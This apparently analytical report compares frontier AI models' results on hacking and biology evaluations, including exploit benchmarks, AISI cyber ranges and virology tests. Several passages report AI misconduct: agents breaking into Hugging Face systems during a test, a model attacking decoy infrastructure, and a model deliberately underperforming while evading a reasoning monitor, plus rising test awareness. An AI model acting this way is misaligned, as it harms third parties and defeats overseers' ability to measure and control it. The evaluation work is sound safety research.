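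Anthropic also runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and grades the worst failure they cause from tier 1, a simple crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 failures in the two lowest tiers, one in tier 3, and none in tier 5. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many in the two lowest tiers (595), a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, all in fully patched software. If the two models were equally able to reach tier 5, the chance of all ten cases coming from Mythos Preview would be about one in a thousand.

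Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks of the announcement. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, has 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the standard defences on. It gives credit for 16 separate capabilities on the way to full control. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in several kinds of software, with the defences off and a two-hour limit per task. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached full control on 21 of the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities and Opus 4.6 on none. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

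| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 tasks | 100% | 100% | None measurable |
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 67%, later 74% | 83% | 2.4, or 1.7 |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | 15 solved | 157 solved | 12 |
| Firefox, partial or full control, 250 attempts | 15.2% | 84% | 29 |
| Firefox without the two main bugs | 7.6% | 85.2% | 70 |
| ExploitBench, full control, 41 tasks | 0 solved | 21 solved | Undefined |

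The ExploitGym ratio depends a little on what counts as a success. The benchmark counts a success only if the model uses the intended vulnerability. Counting other routes to control as well gives totals of 226 and 36 and lowers the ratio to 8. The benchmark's designers think that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow full control. If so, the ratio rises to about 14.

Anthropic ran its own models in all these tests, although ExploitBench's designers checked its results and transcripts. The results still follow a fairly consistent pattern, with moderate gains on tests of reproducing a flaw and very large gains on tests of building a complete exploit. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for exploitation, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot expect to foresee such a leap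 from its own training plans.

### The Last Ones, at two checkpoints

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its performance was still rising when it reached the token limit.

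Three completions against none is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 21% of the time. The average gain of six steps is more informative because it includes every attempt. AISI saw "continued improvement" on its CTF tasks, where Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, and a significant improvement on the longer simulated attacks. Anthropic's results also showed larger gains on tasks that were closer to a whole attack.

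AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which it says finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. Epoch AI identifies the earlier checkpoint as an internal one and the newer checkpoint as the version that Project Glasswing's participants received on April 7. If Epoch AI is right, AISI's first published result understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic released, as the institutes' 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 may also have done for that model.

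If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would produce a split as uneven as 3 and 6 completions in ten attempts each about 37% of the time. Including the results on Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint failed to complete in ten attempts, lowers that figure to about 7%. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is unknown. The improvement on each step may have been small, since about two more percentage points of reliability per step can double the completion rate of a 32-step attack.

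A developer that tests a model only once has to decide whether the result covers later checkpoints. The number of completions in ten attempts rose by three from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos checkpoint, and by three again from the first checkpoint to the second. Taken at face value, the second increase multiplied the odds of finishing the attack by 3.5, without a new model name, release date or system card. AISI likewise concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

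This gap belongs in E in the condition for a safe margin. A developer that tested only the earlier checkpoint would have needed an allowance about as large as the visible change between two flagship models, and ten attempts at each checkpoint are too few to set that allowance precisely.

### Whether hacking ability broke its trend

AISI's time horizons are the main evidence that progress in hacking sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster rate by a wide margin. Over the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, task length would grow 19% if it doubled every eight months and 34% if it doubled every 4.7 months.

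It is unknown how far Mythos Preview exceeded these rates, because AISI had too few long tasks to measure it. AISI measures the horizon at an 80% success rate and limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the results put almost no upper limit on its estimated horizon. The estimates also depend on experts' guesses of how long nearly two-thirds of the tasks would take, since AISI has timed people on only the rest. But the earlier trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them changes the 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0.

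AISI said it could not tell whether the two new models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. But the revision from 8 to 4.7 months came before either model appeared, and it affects planning in either case. A developer that used the November estimate to plan a year ahead would have allowed for growth by a factor of 2.8, whereas the February estimate implies a factor of 5.9.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to avoid relying on any single test. The released version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If Opus 4.6 had been exactly on the trend, Mythos Preview would have added about nine months of ordinary progress in two months. Most of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and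 a test of stealing from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Some observers thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal because many older benchmarks were too close to saturation to separate them. Others thought so because they had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

The smart-contract test supports a break less clearly than its place in that list suggests. Anthropic used 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after January 1, 2026, when the training data of every model it tested had already ended. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But Cheng and colleagues describe the simulated takings as doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5 and place Mythos Preview on that trend line, so on this measure the acceleration began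 with Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The dollar total can also depend heavily on one or two contracts that hold a lot of money.

People who cite Epoch's review to rebut Anthropic have a better case on finding vulnerabilities than on exploiting them. Twenty-one organisations that used Mythos Preview reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. AISLE, a security startup, says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

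Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, and that its advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. The earlier Firefox work supports this, since Opus 4.6 had already found 22 vulnerabilities there. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* accepts that existing models with more computing power and better tools can find serious flaws, and argues that this gives more cause for worry. That may be right about the danger, but the size of the jump is a separate question. If Opus 4.6 could have done much more with a larger budget, part of the apparent gain was in E and L, and the danger existed before the tests showed it.

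### A general index and a five-fold rule

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about rapid AI progress, made a broader objection in a May 2026 post. According to ClawdBytes (2026), he argued that Mythos Preview was on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that much of its gain came from the software tools around the language model. Much like CAISI's scale, the index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, and most of its benchmarks are unrelated to hacking.

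Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch's. In that version, Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend. Anthropic split the history at three points and found that progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the split as before it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw a remarkably clear trend line until Mythos Preview "breaks high". The error bars were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model properly, and Anthropic acknowledged that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the rise look bigger or smaller. A model could easily be on trend in one version of the index and above trend in the other.

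Anterola and colleagues turned the question into a calculation. They wanted a threshold for automated AI research that would fit the policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at once, and took the least demanding common reading of the three. By their rule, a developer crosses the threshold when AI makes progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure the rate as

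r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the index scores of two of the developer's best models and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's index, and Opus 4.6 scored 152. Because the two models are only 61 days apart, the three-month condition means measuring from Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was released on November 24, 2025. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the earlier trend, the paper uses the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The new rate was 2.66 times the old one, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6 instead, the ratio is 3.29.

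The researchers read all of these scores off a chart in the system card and warn that they are imprecise. If every score were off by one point, the ratio of 2.66 could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4, still below the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that threshold. The choice of a factor of five matters much more than the imprecision. Anthropic's own policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, which 2.66 exceeds, but it also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

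The rule has two further limitations for judging a hacking margin. It measures general progress rather than hacking specifically. It also requires three months, so it averages a sudden rise with whatever came before, even though a margin would have to cover the full rise.

### Why the index moved less than the exploits

On the same chart's general index, the step to Mythos Preview looks ordinary. Opus 4.6 gained 7 points over Opus 4.5 in 73 days, already more than twice the rate of the earlier trend, and Mythos Preview gained another 9 points in 61 days. On exploit development, however, Opus 4.6 was near zero, while Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its attempts on Firefox.

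Averaging explains part of the difference. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 50 skills, and each normally gains 10 points between models. If one skill gains 100 points instead, the index rises by 11.8 points, only slightly more than the usual 10. Saturated tests such as Cybench also obscure large gains.

The index can also stay near its trend without a separate leap in hacking, because complete exploits, like completed attacks on The Last Ones, can rise steeply with a moderate gain in general skill. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.4 on CyberGym and 12 on ExploitGym. An index of this type can fit both figures with the same gain in capability if its model has scores climbing about three times as steeply on ExploitGym as on CyberGym. Anthropic describes the ability as a by-product of general improvement, which fits this second explanation better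 than the first.

If hacking ability jumped separately from general skill, the general index is of little use for predicting the next jump. If complete exploits rise steeply with general skill, the index could help, but only for a developer that already knows the score at which the steep rise begins. Nobody could have learned that from Opus 4.6's two successes in several hundred attempts. Partial control, at 15.2%, was the better early sign, but Anthropic graded it only when it built the formal test for Mythos Preview.

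### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, 63 days after Mythos Preview. The interval was almost the same as the previous one, but scores rose much less. According to the system card, as quoted by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 is "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview" on tests of skills such as exploit development. On CyScenarioBench, the benchmark of long attacks on which GPT-5.3-Codex had completed nothing, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, an odds ratio of 1.4. Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

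Saturation could explain a modest gain on the Firefox test or the smart contracts, where scores were already near the maximum, but not on ExploitBench or ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview had left about half the tasks or more unsolved. CyScenarioBench, where the odds ratio was 1.4, also left plenty of room for higher scores.

The next step also seems to have been small, though there is less evidence for this. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the pair as its strongest models for hacking overall and says they "meet or exceed" Mythos 5 across its internal tests, so they may not have improved at all on some of them. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on nearly all the hacking tests in the card, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Firefox, but Opus 5 is in a different tier, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress from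 one Mythos model to the next.

Anthropic's top models therefore made one very large jump in exploit development, then apparently two modest ones. A developer that based its margin only on the last two would have allowed for far less change than the first jump had already brought in 61 days.

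## Hacking tests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days later, on September 3. Between these two models, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.5 on one hacking test and 59 on another, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the test.

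GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest hacking model until GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, and testers ran both on the same tasks. Astra did not strictly replace it, because OpenAI continued the Sol line with GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

### One pair of models, eight tests

OpenAI published most of the scores in the table in Astra's system card and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular published the FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

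| Test | Sol | Astra | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws, five attempts | 78.5% | 100% | Undefined | None |
| ExploitBench, 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5%, or 11.5% | 39.0% | 11, or 4.9 | 1.3 to 92, or 0.9 to 25 |
| ExploitGym, 869 tasks | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| SEC-Bench Pro, 183 tasks | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| SRE-Bench, 262 tasks, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 | 3.7 to 9.0 |
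| SRE-Bench, 262 tasks, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | 59 | 14 to 240 |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 tasks | 1 solved | 10 solved | 17.5 | 2 to 150 |
| FrontierCyber, 226 tasks | 34 solved | 86 solved | 3.5 | 2.2 to 5.5 |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios | 27% | 59% | 3.9 | 0.6 to 26 |

The intervals treat each task as one independent observation. They are probably too wide where the models made several attempts at each task, and too narrow where tasks resemble each other. SRE-Bench's 262 tasks, for instance, come from only 19 programs.

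ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which Anthropic also used for Mythos Preview, test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Only ExploitBench gives partial credit. In SEC-Bench Pro, the model has to find flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. In SRE-Bench, it has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code, and it passes a task only if it meets all six objectives.

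Nearly all the flaws in Sandbox Bench are zero-days, which the software's makers did not know about. OpenAI based its targets on the kinds of software it uses to contain its own models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real products, including databases and mobile devices, and in which nobody plants vulnerabilities or tells the model where to look. Sol completed six of CyScenarioBench's ten long attack scenarios at least once, and Astra completed nine.

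Most of these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. If two models were equally good at Sandbox Bench and had eleven successes between them, a split as uneven as 1 and 10 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. However, the six-point gain on SEC-Bench Pro is within sampling error, and ten scenarios are too few to establish much on their own.

On SRE-Bench, the number of attempts alone changes the odds ratio tenfold. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, Sol's success rate would have risen from 56% with one attempt to 96% with four. It rose only to 69%, so Sol must have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly. Astra solved at least 80 of the 82 tasks that Sol could not solve in four attempts. Much of the jump therefore came from tasks Sol could not do, rather than from greater reliability on tasks it could.

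ExploitGym shows a much smaller jump, even though Astra left more than half the tasks unsolved. The benchmark's designers think only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow full control. If so, the odds ratio rises from 1.7 to between 2.0 and 2.4. OpenAI reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, but Astra's lead on ExploitGym was larger when both models used few tokens, so a test with a tight token limit would have shown a larger jump. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many tokens as Sol, and Irregular estimated that each Astra success cost about a third as much as a Sol success.

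The size of the jump also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, and it would have been larger if the benchmark had contained more easy ones. Irregular groups the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Sol did no better on the easier groups, solving 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, which gives odds ratios of 10, 2.4 and 3.1. Neither model solved any of the seven "elite" challenges.

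Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short challenges, which each test a narrow skill, Sol's success rate for evasion was 51% and Astra's was 52%. The success rate rose from 94% to 100% for network attacks, and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% on evasion in February, so unless Irregular has made those challenges harder, OpenAI's models did not get better at evasion in the following seven months.

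### Answers that leak into a test

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI thought contamination might have inflated the score, because the flaws are public and descriptions of them may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to gain full control.

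Astra received full credit for that task because ExploitBench accepts any route to full control. ExploitGym, which counts only the intended flaw, would probably have rejected the same solution. The choice of rule matters when comparing successive models, because a newer model may have read about more old flaws than its predecessor without being better at exploiting new ones.

To check for this, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control in 39% of its attempts. Sol's score is uncertain because OpenAI's launch post, as it stood two days after the release, gives 5.5%, while the same table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website, gives 11.5%. Either figure is possible, since all three percentages are multiples of 0.5, as ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws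 would produce. The odds ratio between Astra and Sol is 11 with the lower figure and 4.9 with the higher one.

The difference between 100% and 39% doesn't measure the effect of contamination, because the original test pools five attempts and gives partial credit, while the newer one counts only full control and apparently averages over single attempts. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. But Astra kept a large lead over Sol on flaws that could not have been in its training data, so its lead did not depend on memorized flaws. It also discovered and used two zero-days during the test. SRE-Bench supports the same conclusion, because its programs were developed privately.

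Contamination may even have made the original jump look smaller. Sol could have learned from published accounts of old flaws too, which would have raised its score of 78.5%. Astra's score could not exceed 100%, so any help Sol received narrowed the measured gap.

A model can also find answers or other shortcuts while a test is running. In July, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For Astra's system card, OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that runs offline and does not let the model install software during a run. These restrictions give the model fewer chances to cheat or escape the test environment.

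OpenAI also built decoys around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The launch post two days later gives 48% for Sol. If Sol had gained credit through such shortcuts in the main tests, its scores would overstate its hacking ability, and the jump to Astra would be larger than the scores suggest. However, the decoy tests measure a tendency to cheat and do not show that Sol's published scores include any cheating.

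### Changes to the scoring

OpenAI changed several of the tests between the two system cards. It adjusted ExploitBench's scoring to match the public leaderboard and updated the software that runs the test, which together raised scores slightly. Sol's 78.5% can therefore be compared with Astra's 100%, but may not be comparable with earlier published scores.

The grader for SEC-Bench Pro changed more. The public version could not always trace a crash to the right part of the source code, so it rejected some correct answers. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended files stops the crash. The gain from Sol's 79% to Astra's 85% is meaningful only if OpenAI regraded Sol's attempts with the new grader, as it presumably did. Even then, the gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

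ExploitGym scores are also hard to compare across developers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview two hours per task, whereas OpenAI limited tokens instead of time and used a slightly smaller task set. Some of the gap between Mythos Preview's 17% and Astra's 42% may therefore come from Astra's longer runs.

OpenAI also retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench as saturated, so there is no continuous series of scores from GPT-5 to Astra.

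### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On July 9, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol High in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to the night before, after several days of internal tests. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model to receive that rating, and released it two days later.

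A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can take only a high-level goal and devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI did not give a test score for either condition.

OpenAI relied partly on tests in which its own experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or direct the research. Astra had internet access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an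 ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Test conditions may explain the difference, since Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, and OpenAI gave Astra many assistants and up to 41 hours for one target. Irregular and OpenAI may also have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI's results show that Astra could defeat serious defences, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so on "many" critical systems, because OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in detail.

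The August 7 announcement served as a warning, but it concerned a model that already existed. The Critical rating came 25 days later, and no earlier release had given a public sign that Critical was close. In those 25 days, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it did not restart a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28.

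Most users did not receive the model that produced the scores in the table. The public version of Astra refuses to create exploits, and OpenAI initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. The hacking scores therefore measure only the gain in capability, not the gain in what an attacker could get from the public model.

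### Zero Energy

In December 2026, UK AISI published results for all three models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. A model succeeds if it obtains the credential that gives administrative control of the research systems.

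Unlike earlier AISI ranges such as The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route to the goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path. AISI gave the models the objective but no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
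| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 24%. The odds of success would then have risen at least ninefold.

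In an attack with 30 equally hard steps, a fall in the failure rate per step from about 5% to 1% could alone produce that change. But AISI's observations suggest that greater reliability was only part of the explanation. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on any earlier range.

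AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them. GPT-6 Astra, released five months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, completed a much harder range in every uninterrupted run.

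Because of a mistake in the router's settings, the models could reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network, though they still had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this starting point as one of "assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, not whether they can gain that access. If Sol started from the same position, the mistake made the range easier but does not explain why only the Astra models succeeded. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

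The network also had no security team watching for intruders, and no person or AI responded to alerts, though automated protection ran on its computers. This omission matters more because avoiding detection is the skill on which Astra barely improved in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, long enough for a competent security team to respond if it noticed the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

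Other conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. Real networks are usually larger and rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy does not have, but many contain old and badly maintained systems that are easier to attack.

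AISI describes the results as a lower limit on what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own. He did not think the test proved that they could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

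Zero Energy is stronger evidence for the second condition of OpenAI's Critical rating than for the first. The models were given a single goal and devised their own attack on a hardened network, although the router mistake shortened their route. AISI thought their behaviour supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are Critical. AISI ran the test after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, too late to warn of the rating in advance.

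### Small gains after Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested a version of it from November 10 to 13, shortly before the release. Both models solved every completed run on the Zero Energy range, so their success rates there cannot show an improvement. The range was already saturated when AISI first published results from it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost 61% less than its predecessor's and took 64% less time. Lower output prices could explain the fall in cost, but not the similar fall in running time. The newer model probably found the route more efficiently or made fewer unsuccessful attempts along the way. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many runs.

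Irregular found no improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If Irregular used the same tests as before, saturation cannot explain this, because GPT-6 Astra had left 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges unsolved. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable models for hacking. Mowshowitz found the tests hard to interpret and judged the gain moderate. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier of hacking ability, but GPT-6 Astra was already there, so the gain could be small or zero.

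A flat score is also less reassuring than it was for earlier models, because the newer ones may be better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI instructed Sol and GPT-6 Astra to deliberately answer questions about dangerous subjects badly without being caught. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not detect such behaviour reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

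None of this shows that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in Irregular's tests. Astra hid its mistakes only when OpenAI told it to, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy would be hard to explain if it were generally trying to look weak. A developer should still allow in E for the possibility that a model held back when setting a margin.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical as well. Its framework has no higher level, so a future model could be much better at hacking and still receive the same rating.

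## Biology tests and uplift trials

The odds of success on one hacking test rose by a factor of 59 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The odds on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about failed laboratory experiments, rose by a factor of about 1.2. Most other biology scores barely changed, and some fell.

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds in biology. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Its tests for High therefore focus on laboratory work.

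### Four tests of laboratory knowledge

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four of these tests. For three of them, the indicative threshold is roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts reach. For the fourth, the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
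|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 virologists, average 22.1% | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In ProtocolQA, the model has to find a serious error in a widely published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work, so a model cannot have read the answers. The tacit-knowledge questions are multiple-choice, and OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, have never published them.

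Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones. If every question had five statements and test-takers judged each one independently, the experts' score of 22% would correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, and Astra's 56% to 89%. Astra's lead over the experts is large on either measure, but all-or-nothing scoring makes it look larger.

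Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests by adjusted scores, which count refusals as correct, and on two by raw scores. It is below the threshold on ProtocolQA by both measures, though its adjusted score there is consistent with a true rate from 36% to 55%, a range that just includes the threshold.

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench is below 50%, but a model can saturate a test well below 100% if the questions it still gets wrong are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

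### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the rise in scores on the virology test had happened by April 2025. In the paper that introduced the test that month, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, twice the experts' average and already above the threshold OpenAI now uses. Random guessing on a question with four statements succeeds about 6% of the time, so o3's score was nearly three-quarters of the way from chance to the 57.8% that SecureBio later measured for Astra.

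SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same sets of questions before the models were released. The scores below leave out questions that a model refused.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds ratio, Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% | 57.8% | 1.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 1.0 |
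| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | About 60% | Not reported | None |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2%, or about 59% | 67.6% | 59.2% | 0.7 |

The comparison from Sol to Astra skips a version, because OpenAI released an updated Sol in August 2026, between the two.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who took the virology test, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. Once a model outscores every expert, comparisons with the experts can't show further gains.

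World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have, and the models answer in their own words. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave Sol's score as 68%, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5's, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. But SecureBio had published a score of 53.2% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5, which would make the gain nearly 15 points. The released model may have been better than the checkpoint, or the test conditions may have changed.

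Astra then scored lower than Sol. OpenAI first published a score of 61.6% for Astra, but Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected this to 59.2% on October 30. SecureBio had let Astra search the web during the test, but not the models it was compared with. The correction increased Sol's lead from 6 points to more than 8.

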